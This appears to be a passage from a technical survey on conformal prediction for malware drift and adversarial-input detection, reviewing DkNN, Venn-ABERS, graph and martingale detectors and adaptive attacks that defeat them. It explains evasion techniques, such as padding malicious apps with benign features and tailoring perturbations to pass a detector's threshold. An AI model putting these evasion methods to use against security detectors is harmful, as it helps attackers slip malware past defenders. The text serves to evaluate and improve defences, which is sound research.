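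The large gap in the inductive row must then come from how the search chose the thresholds or how the software produced the probabilities. Even without rejection, F1 was 0.405 in the probability runs and 0.440 in the p-value runs, so the underlying predictions differed too. In the Marvin test, the gap depended on how strict the threshold was. With thresholds at the first quartile of correctly detected malware, recall among accepted apps was 90% for p-values and 67% for probabilities. With thresholds at the median, recall was 87% and 81%, respectively.

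P-values are more clearly useful when there are many classes, because they put all the classes on one scale. Jordaney trained a classifier on families of Windows malware and left out one family, Tracur. The classifier gave some Tracur programs a probability above 0.5 of belonging to a known family, but their p-values were all close to zero.

A standard conformal method can also fail under drift. Barbero and colleagues tested CP-Reject, which predicts the class with the highest credibility, and found that its F1 was almost the same on the Android apps it accepted as on those it rejected. They attribute this to drift violating the exchangeability assumption. But CP-Reject also used a random forest and a different score, so the test doesn't show that the violation alone caused the result.

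### The cost of rejected apps

In the Android test, the share of rejected apps started near the 15% set during calibration and rose each year. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that, by one estimate, an average company can review. But the whole collection contains only about 142 apps per day. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. Rejecting 15% of those would leave 1,500 to review, while a team that can review 80 a day could handle a rejection rate of only 0.8%.

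Barbero and colleagues also tried minimising rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or higher on the calibration data. This kept the rejection rate below 10% throughout, but F1 on accepted apps fell below 0.8 as the malware changed. Some rejections can be handled without an analyst. For example, a website can present a CAPTCHA to the owner of a suspected fake account.

A rising rejection rate is itself a sign that the classifier needs retraining. Retraining requires labels, and so does the search for new thresholds.

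### Results on apps from 2021 to 2024

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested the inductive and cross-conformal evaluators on newer Android apps. They trained on 67,953 apps from 2021 and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they retrained the classifiers with 400 newly labelled apps. They set the rejection threshold from the previous six months' scores, aiming to reject 400 apps a month, or 11.7% of arrivals on average. This method replaced the original threshold search, so the test is not an exact replication.

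The table includes DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The last column gives the share of each month's errors that were among the 400 most uncertain predictions.

| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, distance from boundary | 30.4% | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Drebin, inductive | 31.5% | 37.5% | 27.2% |
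| Drebin, cross-conformal | 32.2% | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin, inductive | 37.7% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% |

Rejection by p-value raised F1 by 6 to 7 percentage points, while rejection by the classifier's own score lowered it by about 7. Yet the predictions ranked most uncertain by p-value included slightly fewer errors. Herzog and colleagues explain that the effect on F1 depends on which class the score marks as uncertain. Rejecting a correct malware verdict lowers F1, but rejecting a correct benign verdict doesn't affect it. A p-value compares each malware verdict with other malware, which often lies near the decision boundary, so rejection by p-value probably removes fewer of these verdicts than rejection by raw distance from the boundary. The methods also selected different apps for retraining,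 which may explain some of the difference.

The gain was much smaller than in the earlier Android test, and F1 on accepted apps stayed below 50%. About three quarters of the errors were outside the 400 most uncertain predictions. The p-values also separated right from wrong predictions less well over time. For DeepDrebin with the cross-conformal evaluator, the probability that a wrong prediction looked more uncertain than a right one fell from 0.71 in the first six months to 0.61 in the last six. With softmax, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

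Herzog and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of classifier and score, none of them conformal. In nine, rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps. One of the scores came from CADE, which *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes as a later drift detector that also explains why a sample is new. Rejecting by CADE's distance score raised F1 by 4.2 points, but rejecting the same classifier's predictions by softmax lowered it by 35.5 points.

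### A p-value without a guarantee

Exchangeability fails in this application because the method is meant to detect new apps that differ from old ones. Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility as a high probability that an app has drifted. But credibility is a p-value, not the probability of drift, which also depends on how common drifted apps are.

The bound on rejecting correct predictions also no longer holds, since benign apps change over time too. Reweighting the calibration data can't correct for new malware families. Only their measured performance supports using p-values here, and the results from 2021–2024 show that it can vary a lot between data sets.

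The method works best on gradual change. As malware changes, its features match the old malicious patterns less well, so it moves towards and then across the decision boundary. Just after it crosses, the classifier labels it benign, but it fits that label unusually poorly, so its p-value is low and the method rejects the prediction. If it moves further into the benign region, its p-value rises again and the method is less likely to reject it.

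Malware authors can also deliberately move their apps into that region. Suppose a malicious app is 0.1 units from the decision boundary, on the benign side, where its p-value is 0.02, below the rejection threshold of 0.05. Its author adds harmless components whose weights move it another unit in the benign direction. If the typical benign app is 1.1 units from the boundary, the p-value rises to about 0.5 and the method accepts the app as benign, though it is just as harmful.

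Jordaney notes that malware authors often design programs to be indistinguishable from benign ones, which gives these programs high p-values for the wrong class. The drift experiments test the method only on changes found in collected malware, so they don't measure how well it would handle an author who knows the detector and designs an app to pass it.

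## Detectors of adversarial inputs built on conformal scores

A malicious app can pass as benign if its author adds enough harmless components, because Drebin's score only adds up the weights of an app's features. Other researchers have looked for scores that are harder to manipulate. They hypothesize that an adversarial example has the features of one class and the label of another, so it should fit no class well. It would then have a low p-value for every label, and its low credibility would set off an alarm.

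Most of these detectors date from 2018 to 2020, and many were tested on small networks and small images. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. The attacks described here targeted the classifier but not the detector, which is the easiest case for the defender.

### Why an altered input might fit no class

The first layers of a deep network respond to simple patterns in an image, such as edges and colours, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that a small change to the pixels has a small effect in the first layers, which grows in the later ones. If a network mistakes an altered image of a cat for a dog, some layer must have moved the image's representation away from those of cats and towards those of dogs.

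A real photograph of a dog usually has features like those of other dogs at every layer of the network. In the altered image, the late features are evidence against "cat" and the early features are evidence against "dog", so a score that combines the layers should be high for both labels. To prevent this, the attacker would have to match a dog's features at every layer, including the first, and the picture may then no longer look like a cat to a person.

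This reasoning doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change. A detector based on it might therefore catch attacks nobody has seen before, and a developer could calibrate the detector using only ordinary images.

However, layers can also disagree on ordinary images, because the first layers separate classes poorly. A cat on grass, for example, may have much the same colours as a dog on grass. A conformal alarm therefore flags an altered image only if the layers disagree on it more than they do on nearly all ordinary images. The score also has to measure this disagreement. One minus the softmax probability can't, because it uses only the network's final output.

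Papernot and McDaniel found some support for the hypothesis on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes. At each layer, they counted the different labels among an image's 75 nearest training images. This number fell from early to late layers, but in the early layers it was higher for attacked images than for ordinary ones. The early features of attacked images were therefore unusually ambiguous and did not simply match the original class.

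### Class densities and empty sets

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their density score on adversarial images. An altered image should get an empty set, meaning "I don't know", if the attack has moved its features outside every class.

They used four methods to attack the first 200 ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. For two of them, DeepFool and FGSM (fast gradient sign method), any wrong label counted as a success. DeepFool moves an image just across the nearest class boundary, and FGSM shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The other two, L-BFGS-B and PGD (projected gradient descent), were used to make the network predict a wrong class chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of prediction sets that contained each label.

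| Attack | True label, α = 0.5 | Attacker's label, α = 0.5 | True label, α = 0.25 | Attacker's label, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (any wrong class) | 51.0 | 38.5 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| FGSM (any wrong class) | 49.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| L-BFGS-B (chosen class) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| PGD (chosen class) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 |

Under DeepFool and FGSM, the sets contained the true label about as often as they should for ordinary images, so at α = 0.25, at most 23% of the DeepFool images and 25% of the FGSM images could have had empty sets. The method allows empty sets for up to 25% of ordinary images, so an alarm for empty sets would have been of little use. At least 45% of the sets for each of these attacks contained both the true label and the attacker's label. A user can tell from such a set that the answer is uncertain, but not that someone has altered the image.

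The targeted attacks were easier to detect. At α = 0.5, at least 98% of the L-BFGS-B sets and 80% of the PGD sets contained neither label, and Hechtlinger and colleagues report that most sets were empty. They explain that reaching a particular class takes a larger change than reaching the nearest one. But about 25% of ordinary ImageNet images also got empty sets at this level. At α = 0.25, only 31.5% of the PGD sets were certain to contain neither label.

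The same method returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise, even at α = 0.01. Noise resembles none of the classes, but a slightly altered photograph can stay within the normal range of its original class.

### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel built the layer-by-layer comparison into a method called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, or DkNN. It uses an ordinary trained network and doesn't change its training:

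1. Pass the training images through the network and store their features at each layer.
2. For a new image, find the k training images with the most similar features at each layer.
3. For each candidate label y, count the neighbours that have a different label, and add these counts over all the layers. The total is the nonconformity score s(x, y).
4. Compare s(x, y) with the scores of n calibration images, each computed with its true label:

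 p(y) = (number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / n

The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, so its prediction can differ from the network's. Its p-value formula omits the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator, so a p-value can be zero and the method can flag ordinary images slightly too often. With 750 calibration images, no ties and a threshold of 0.05, it would flag up to 5.06% of ordinary images, compared with 4.93% under the usual formula.

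Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5. Of twenty calibration images, ten score 0, four score 1, three score 2, and the other three score 4, 7 and 9. The table shows an ordinary photograph of a cat and two altered ones that the network classifies as dogs.

| Image | Neighbours at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Scores (cat, dog) | p-values (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4 cats, 1 dog | 5 cats | 5 cats | 1, 14 | 0.50, 0.00 |
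| Cat altered by a strong attack | 4 cats, 1 dog | 2 cats, 3 dogs | 5 dogs | 9, 6 | 0.05, 0.10 |
| Cat altered by a weak attack | 4 cats, 1 dog | 4 cats, 1 dog | 5 dogs | 7, 8 | 0.10, 0.05 |

At layer 3, all the neighbours of both altered images are dogs, so this layer gives no reason to doubt the network's answer. The earlier layers lower the credibility to 0.10, and an alarm set at 0.1 flags both images. In the weak attack, "cat" has the larger p-value, so DkNN also recovers the right answer. The missing 1 matters with so few calibration images, because the usual formula would give a credibility of 3/21, or 0.14, and neither image would be flagged.

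### Results on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images for each of two digit datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). For the traffic signs, they used 850 calibration images. They tested three attacks: FGSM; BIM, which repeats FGSM in many small steps; and CW, which searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the network alone, then from DkNN.

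| Data | Ordinary images | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2, 99.1 | 27.1, 54.9 | 0.7, 16.8 | 0.7, 94.4 |
| SVHN | 90.6, 90.9 | 9.3, 28.6 | 4.7, 17.9 | 4.7, 80.5 |
| GTSRB | 93.4, 93.6 | 12.3, 22.3 | 6.5, 13.6 | 3.0, 74.5 |

DkNN lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images and recovered most of the right answers under CW. But Papernot and McDaniel ran CW with its confidence margin set to zero, so the attack could stop as soon as the wrong class narrowly won. For such images, as for the weakly altered cat, the network's earlier layers still point to the right class. BIM had the same perturbation budget as FGSM but did more damage, and DkNN classified fewer than one in five BIM images correctly.

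A method that gives many wrong answers can still be a good detector if those answers have low credibility. On the attacked traffic signs, DkNN's credibility was below 0.5 for most images, while the softmax probability of the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. This is an improvement over softmax, but flagging every image with credibility below 0.5 could also flag up to half of ordinary images.

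Papernot and McDaniel judged credibility mainly by plotting it against accuracy, reasoning that answers with a credibility of 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time. But credibility is not the probability of being right. Even a perfect classifier would give some correct answers low credibility, because some ordinary images are always less typical than others.

They also tested the method on unfamiliar inputs. With the digit detector, average credibility was 6% for letters and 9% for digits rotated by 45 degrees, while the average softmax probabilities were 33% and 31%. With the house-number detector, photographs of objects and animals had an average credibility of 15%, compared with 52% for softmax. DkNN was clearly better than softmax at marking these images as strange, but the 15% average suggests that a detector that flags inputs with credibility below 5% would miss many of the photographs.

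The later method *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neighbour counts with distances. At each layer, it uses t-tests to check whether the neighbours from one class are closer than those from another, then combines the results across layers. It abstains unless the evidence for some class is strong, so here a *low* p-value leads to an answer. It also rejects images that lie too far from every validation example of the predicted class, even if their neighbours all agree.

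Dziedzic and colleagues, who include Papernot, say that DkNN's estimate of uncertainty is not statistically well-founded. This criticism is fair if credibility is read as the probability that a prediction is right. It is less fair when applied to the false alarm rate, because DkNN's p-values are ordinary conformal p-values apart from the missing 1. The t-tests in p-DkNN don't rank a new image against calibration scores, so the conformal bound on false alarms doesn't apply to them.

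### Comparison with other detectors

Papernot and McDaniel had not turned DkNN into a detector with a fixed decision rule, so Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, made one. They computed DkNN's p-values for ordinary and attacked images and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. They compared it with three other detectors trained in the same way:

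- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.
- NNIF, Cohen and colleagues' own detector, finds the training images that most helped the network reach its answer and checks whether they are also among the image's nearest neighbours. For attacked images, the two groups overlap much less.

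The table gives AUROC in percent, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100. JSMA makes large changes to only a few pixels, and EAD is a variant of CW that favours changing fewer pixels.

| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.8, 93.7 | 98.2, 92.3 | 99.8, 99.9 | 100.0, 100.0 |
| JSMA | 95.4, 83.5 | 95.7, 78.6 | 99.6, 96.4 | 99.5, 97.5 |
| DeepFool | 95.8, 76.7 | 95.8, 51.6 | 97.5, 62.1 | 99.3, 77.2 |
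| CW | 96.9, 93.8 | 97.8, 67.8 | 96.5, 74.4 | 99.5, 96.5 |
| PGD | 86.8, 73.8 | 93.2, 73.7 | 94.7, 78.5 | 98.3, 96.6 |
| EAD | 85.2, 78.4 | 83.5, 51.1 | 89.4, 62.9 | 95.1, 74.9 |

DkNN usually did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, but it did much better on CIFAR-100 under DeepFool, CW and EAD. On images of house numbers, it had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors under every attack.

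The DkNN figures use features from only the last layer before the output, while the figures for the other three detectors use all the layers. Cohen and colleagues report that DkNN did very poorly with all the layers, whereas the others often improved. This counts against the hypothesis, which depends on disagreement between layers, but doesn't refute it, because Cohen and colleagues used a much deeper network (ResNet-34) than Papernot and McDaniel did and fed the p-values into a trained classifier instead of using credibility directly.

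The comparison also favours all four detectors because Cohen and colleagues discarded every image that the network misclassified before any attack. Such images are often ambiguous, and in real use they would probably cause many of the false alarms.

A detector trained on known attacks may fail on new ones. When Cohen and colleagues trained the DkNN version only on FGSM images, its AUROC under DeepFool fell only from 95.8% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 76.7% to 62.4% under DeepFool and from 78.4% to 62.7% under EAD. The trained classifier also loses the bound on false alarms, but a user could restore it by treating the classifier's output as a new score and ranking it against the scores of held-out ordinary images.

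### Two probabilities for one label

*Detecting adversarial manipulation using inductive Venn-ABERS predictors* (Peck, Goossens and Saeys, 2020) uses a method related to conformal prediction that works with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. A Venn-ABERS predictor gives two estimates of the probability that the label is 1, and a large gap between them means that the calibration data provide little information about similar inputs.

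A trained network gives each calibration image a score, with higher scores favouring label 1. The method turns these scores into probabilities using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It fits the curve twice, once with the new image added under label 0 and once under label 1. The values of the two curves at the new image's score are p₀ and p₁. On exchangeable data, one of the two is always perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 have label 1. Nobody knows which one, so the guarantee is most useful when p₀ and p₁ are close.

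Suppose three calibration images with label 0 have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three with label 1 have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A new image scores 0.5. The curve at 0.5 is 0 if the image is added with label 0 and 1 if it is added with label 1. This gap of 1 is the widest possible, and it occurs because no calibration image has a similar score. Another new image scores 0.95. Adding it with label 1 gives p₁ = 1. Adding it with label 0 gives p₀ = 3/4, because the curve can't fall and so must average the new 0 with the three 1s below it. The gap is therefore 0.25. With 999 calibration images of label 1, it would be only 0.001.

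Peck and colleagues reject an image if p₁ − p₀ is larger than a threshold. Otherwise they combine the two values into one probability, p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), and label the image 1 if it is above 0.5.

They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by seven attacks, including DeepFool, FGSM and PGD, and then tested it on new images altered by the same attacks. Because they did not set it from a significance level, the threshold had no built-in limit on false alarms.

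The table shows how adding the detector affects performance on ordinary images. The accuracy with the detector counts a rejected wrong answer as correct, so it isn't quite comparable with the accuracy without it. The last two columns follow from the error rates that Peck and colleagues report.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ordinary images rejected | Attacked images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
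| Zeros and ones | 100% | 98.52% | about 2% | 100% |
| T-shirts and trousers | 99.75% | 96.88% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Planes and cars | 96.69% | 74.38% | 30% | 100% |
| Cats and dogs | 89.87% | 72.94% | 27% | 35% |

On images of zeros and ones and of clothing, the detector rejected almost every attacked image with little loss on ordinary images. On planes and cars, it also rejected 30% of ordinary images, and only about 70% of ordinary images were both accepted and classified correctly. On cats and dogs, it rejected attacked images only slightly more often than ordinary ones. Peck and colleagues suggest that a better network would improve the cats and dogs results.

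The result for planes and cars depended heavily on the threshold. When Peck and colleagues chose it using only DeepFool images, accuracy on ordinary images was 93.62%, and the reported error rates imply that the detector rejected about 7% of ordinary images and 94% of attacked ones. For most users this would be a better compromise than the threshold chosen with all seven attacks, although the detector now accepted about two in five wrong answers on ordinary images.

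The detector uses only the network's final score and doesn't check whether an image's early features match its label. On zeros and ones, ordinary images had gaps close to 0, while DeepFool images had gaps of around 0.5 because DeepFool stops just past the boundary between the classes, where calibration images are rare. An altered image with a score deep inside the wrong class would have a narrow gap, like the image that scored 0.95 in the worked example, and the detector would accept it.

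### A detector for graphs

A graph neural network classifies objects made of linked parts, such as molecules, where the atoms are the graph's points and the bonds are its links. An attacker can change the network's answer by adding or removing links. *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that scores the graph alone, like the label-free alarm described earlier.

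A second graph neural network is trained to tell altered copies of the training graphs from the originals. Its output is the nonconformity score, and a held-out set of ordinary graphs provides the calibration scores. Unrealistic altered graphs would lower the detection rate, but the bound on false alarms would still hold.

Ennadir and colleagues tested the false alarm rate on four collections of molecules and proteins. Their detector flagged 2.7% to 6.3% of ordinary graphs when the limit was 5%, and 6.3% to 11.3% when it was 10%. Their p-value leaves the new graph out of its own count, which can raise the false alarm rate when data are scarce. With 20 calibration graphs and no ties, a detector with a 5% limit would flag ordinary graphs 9.5% of the time. One of the four collections has only 187 graphs in total.

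On test sets with equal numbers of ordinary and altered graphs, the detector correctly classified 82.9% to 96.1% of them, depending on the data, the network and the size of the change. Accuracy averages over both kinds of graph, so the detection rate for altered graphs can be much lower. With a 5% false alarm rate, for example, an accuracy of 82.9% would mean that the detector caught only 71% of the altered graphs.

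The altered graphs were also a weak test. Ennadir and colleagues made them by adding random noise, and trained the detector on the same kind of noise. An attacker would instead search for the few changes most likely to fool the classifier. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise one kind of noise while keeping false alarms near a chosen limit, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would catch deliberate attacks.

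### Betting against exchangeability

When inputs arrive one after another, a detector can combine evidence from many of them. A test with a 1% false alarm rate on each input keeps raising false alarms as more inputs arrive, but a sequential test can limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs.

The test needs independent p-values, so it ranks each new input among all the earlier ones instead of against a fixed calibration set. It breaks ties at random and then adds the input to the pool. If the inputs are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale, which dates from 2003, is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against this pattern at fair odds.

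The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a betting function f(p) whose average over all values from 0 to 1 is 1. After each input, the capital changes as follows:

 new capital = old capital × f(p)

If the inputs are exchangeable, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. *Conformal e-testing* (2020) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the probability of the capital ever exceeding c is then at most 1/c. A user who raises an alarm when the capital passes 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

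Suppose the gambler expects strange inputs and uses f(p) = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three inputs in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125, which sets off the alarm.

A single altered input usually won't raise the gambler's capital enough to trigger an alarm. Even a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the capital by only about 16. This bet loses about 18% on a typical ordinary input, so about 14 more of them erase the gain. If many ordinary inputs came first, the gambler may also have very little capital left. Betting only part of the capital slows both the losses and the gains.

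The gambler could choose a bet that reacts to a single input, such as one that pays 100 times the stake if the p-value is at most 0.01 and nothing otherwise. But an ordinary input would almost certainly bankrupt the gambler on the first bet, so this is the same as using a 1% alarm once and then switching it off.

Sequence tests have an advantage when an attacker sends many inputs that look *too* typical. Credibility alarms don't react to p-values close to 1, but a gambler who bets on high p-values makes money if there are too many of them. The gambler has to bet on the right pattern, though. According to the documentation of MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, no single test can detect every violation of exchangeability, so running several that are sensitive to different patterns is often useful.

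Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, applied this approach to sequences of images. They adjusted the images' features using the network's gradients and local intrinsic dimension, the quantity behind the LID detector, and computed p-values from the adjusted features. They report that the test efficiently detected images made with the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks under different settings. Such a test flags the whole sequence, so someone still has to find out which images caused the alarm. Ordinary drift, such as a new camera or a change in the weather, can also set it off.

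## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detectors described so far faced attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who also knows about the detector can look for an altered input that gets past both. Let q be the threshold above which the alarm counts a score as strange. To change an input x, the attacker needs an altered input x′ and a wrong label y′ that satisfy

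 ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and s(x′, y′) ≤ q

Calibration ensures that few ordinary inputs score above q. It does not limit how many inputs near x score below q under a wrong label, and the attacker needs only one. Lowering the false alarm rate raises q, which helps the attacker.

Suppose 10,000 slightly altered versions of a photograph fool a classifier, and the detector flags 9,990 of them. The detection rate is 99.9% if the attacker picks a version at random, but zero if the attacker searches for one of the ten that pass and uses it. The false alarm rate on ordinary photographs is the same in both cases.

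Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but can't see the trained detector or the exact training data. Keeping the parameters secret is weak protection, because this attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead, and inputs that fool one model often fool another.

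### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which compares an image's neighbours at every layer of a network, was tested by its designers against an adaptive attack. They altered each image so that its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class, assuming that its later-layer features would then do the same. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of SVHN house numbers when the limit was 0.1.

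The designers replied that many of the successful images had become ambiguous and others now showed the wrong digit, so a person would have misread them too. This is a fair objection for digits, where a few extra dark pixels can close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. But the attack forces the first layer's features to match another digit's, and because that layer is the closest to the pixels, this is likely to redraw the digit. The visible changes may therefore come from this particular attack, and a different one might not need them.

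Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) argued in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that an attacker does not need to match the first layer. DkNN adds up the neighbours with other labels over all layers, so an attacker can leave the first layer mostly unchanged and reduce the number of such neighbours at later layers. In the earlier three-layer example, the strong attack left four cats among the neighbours at layer 1 and two at layer 2, which gave "dog" a score of 6 and a credibility of 0.10. If the attacker also replaces the two cats at layer 2 with dogs, the score falls to 4 and the credibility rises to 0.15. An alarm set at 0.1 then does not go off, although four of the five neighbours at layer 1 are still cats.

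Counting neighbours also makes it harder to compute a useful gradient, because a count changes in jumps. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth approximation and followed its gradient. They compared their attack with the designers' attack on MNIST. The table gives the size of the change as the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Size and credibility are averages over successful attacks, except in the first row.

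| Attack | DkNN accuracy | Size of change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Designers' attack, at most 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, at most 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Designers' attack, ℓ2 norm of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, ℓ2 norm of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell to zero. Some of the attacked images were also ambiguous, especially those under the ℓ2 budget, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Attacks under the per-pixel budget usually spread the change over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning.

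The drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence against the detector. BIM, an attack not designed to evade the detector, had already reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 16.8% with a budget of 0.25. The more important measure is how many of the wrong answers have enough credibility to pass.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested this by rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, a loss of 7.7 percentage points, consistent with the 10% limit on false alarms. But 28% of the attacks with a budget of 0.2 passed, as did 43% of those with a budget of 0.3. Attacks with the smaller budget changed the answer for about 82% of the test images, so DkNN accepted a wrong answer for roughly 23% of all test images.

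These figures probably make DkNN look better than it is, because the attack was designed to make small changes, not to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a better warning sign than softmax. They also noted that house numbers and traffic signs include more ordinary images with low credibility than MNIST does, so a credibility threshold would reduce accuracy more on those datasets.

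In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate the mix of labels among an image's neighbours, which gave them a more accurate gradient. Their attacks reached a mean credibility of 0.46 with an average ℓ2 change of 3.0. They compared this with the 0.10 that Sitawarin and Wagner obtained under the per-pixel budget, but not with the 0.38 from the ℓ2 attack, so the improvement was smaller than it appears.

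Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the attacks but also rejected 47.5% of ordinary images.

### The Venn–ABERS detector

Peck and colleagues tested their two-class detector, which rejects an image when its two probability estimates are far apart, against three kinds of attack. They first ran seven standard attacks against the classifier alone. They then ran the same seven against the classifier and detector together, estimating the gradients by trial. Finally, they ran an attack they had designed for this detector. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the detector accepted.

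| Task | Classifier attacked alone | Standard attacks on both | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.0% | 0.9% | 100% |
| T-shirts and trousers | 0.03% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Planes and cars | 0.0% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Cats and dogs | 61.1% | 40.8% | 100% |

The tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the first three tasks and to under 2% on cats and dogs. Because the detector uses only the network's final score, the attacker only has to match the score of a calibration image from the other class that the detector accepts.

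Testing with only the standard attacks would have led a tester to conclude that the detector for zeros and ones stops 99% of wrong answers. Peck and colleagues write that attacks which take the detector into account have very limited success. This holds for the standard attacks on three of the four tasks, but not for the tailored attack.

On planes and cars, the more lenient threshold, chosen using only DeepFool images, accepted 30% of the wrong answers from standard attacks on both models, while the stricter one accepted 5%.

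Peck and colleagues defended the detector by pointing out that fooling it took larger changes to the images than fooling the classifier alone, and that most of these changes were visible as grain or blur. Almost all were obvious under the per-pixel norm, but changes to images of cats and dogs were generally subtle under the ℓ2 norm. They also compared the detector with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, and concluded that the detector was more robust because the attacks on it made larger changes.

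That comparison is unequal because the attack on the adversarially trained networks could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while the attack on the detector had no limit and continued until it succeeded. If a network withstands every change up to 0.3, fooling it takes a larger change, but an attack capped at 0.3 can't measure how much larger.

A fair test would give both attacks the same budget and count the ordinary images on which each defence withstands the attack. For the detector, this count can't exceed the number of ordinary images that it accepts and labels correctly before any attack. The first column of figures below gives this upper limit, calculated from the published error rates. The second gives the accuracy of adversarial training under attack.

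| Task | Detector, highest possible | Adversarial training, measured at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | about 98% | 97.1% |
| T-shirts and trousers | about 94% | 85.0% |
| Planes and cars | about 70% | 29.2% |
| Cats and dogs | about 68% | 3.5% |

On zeros and ones, the detector could beat adversarial training by at most about one percentage point, and only if it stopped nearly every attack within the budget. It could win by a larger margin on the photographs. But the budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, a common budget for small colour photographs, so adversarial training was unusually difficult there. On cats and dogs, the adversarially trained classifier was right on only 55% of ordinary images, little better than guessing.

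Peck and colleagues plotted the sizes of the changes but did not report the detector's accuracy at a fixed budget. Its accuracy must fall from the ceiling to almost zero as the budget grows. Until someone measures how quickly it falls, the claim that the detector is more robust than adversarial training remains unproven.

### The record of other detectors

Conformal detectors fail against informed attackers, as do many other detectors. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from seven papers and found that an attacker with perfect knowledge could evade all of them. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it only slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

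One of these detectors was a network trained with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST that targeted the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change to the image rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even when attackers didn't know about the detector, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of ordinary images.

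They also found that the choice of attack objective is critical, because the most obvious one often made a detector look much more robust than it was. This matches the results for DkNN and the Venn–ABERS detector, where the first adaptive attack was much weaker than a later or more specific one.

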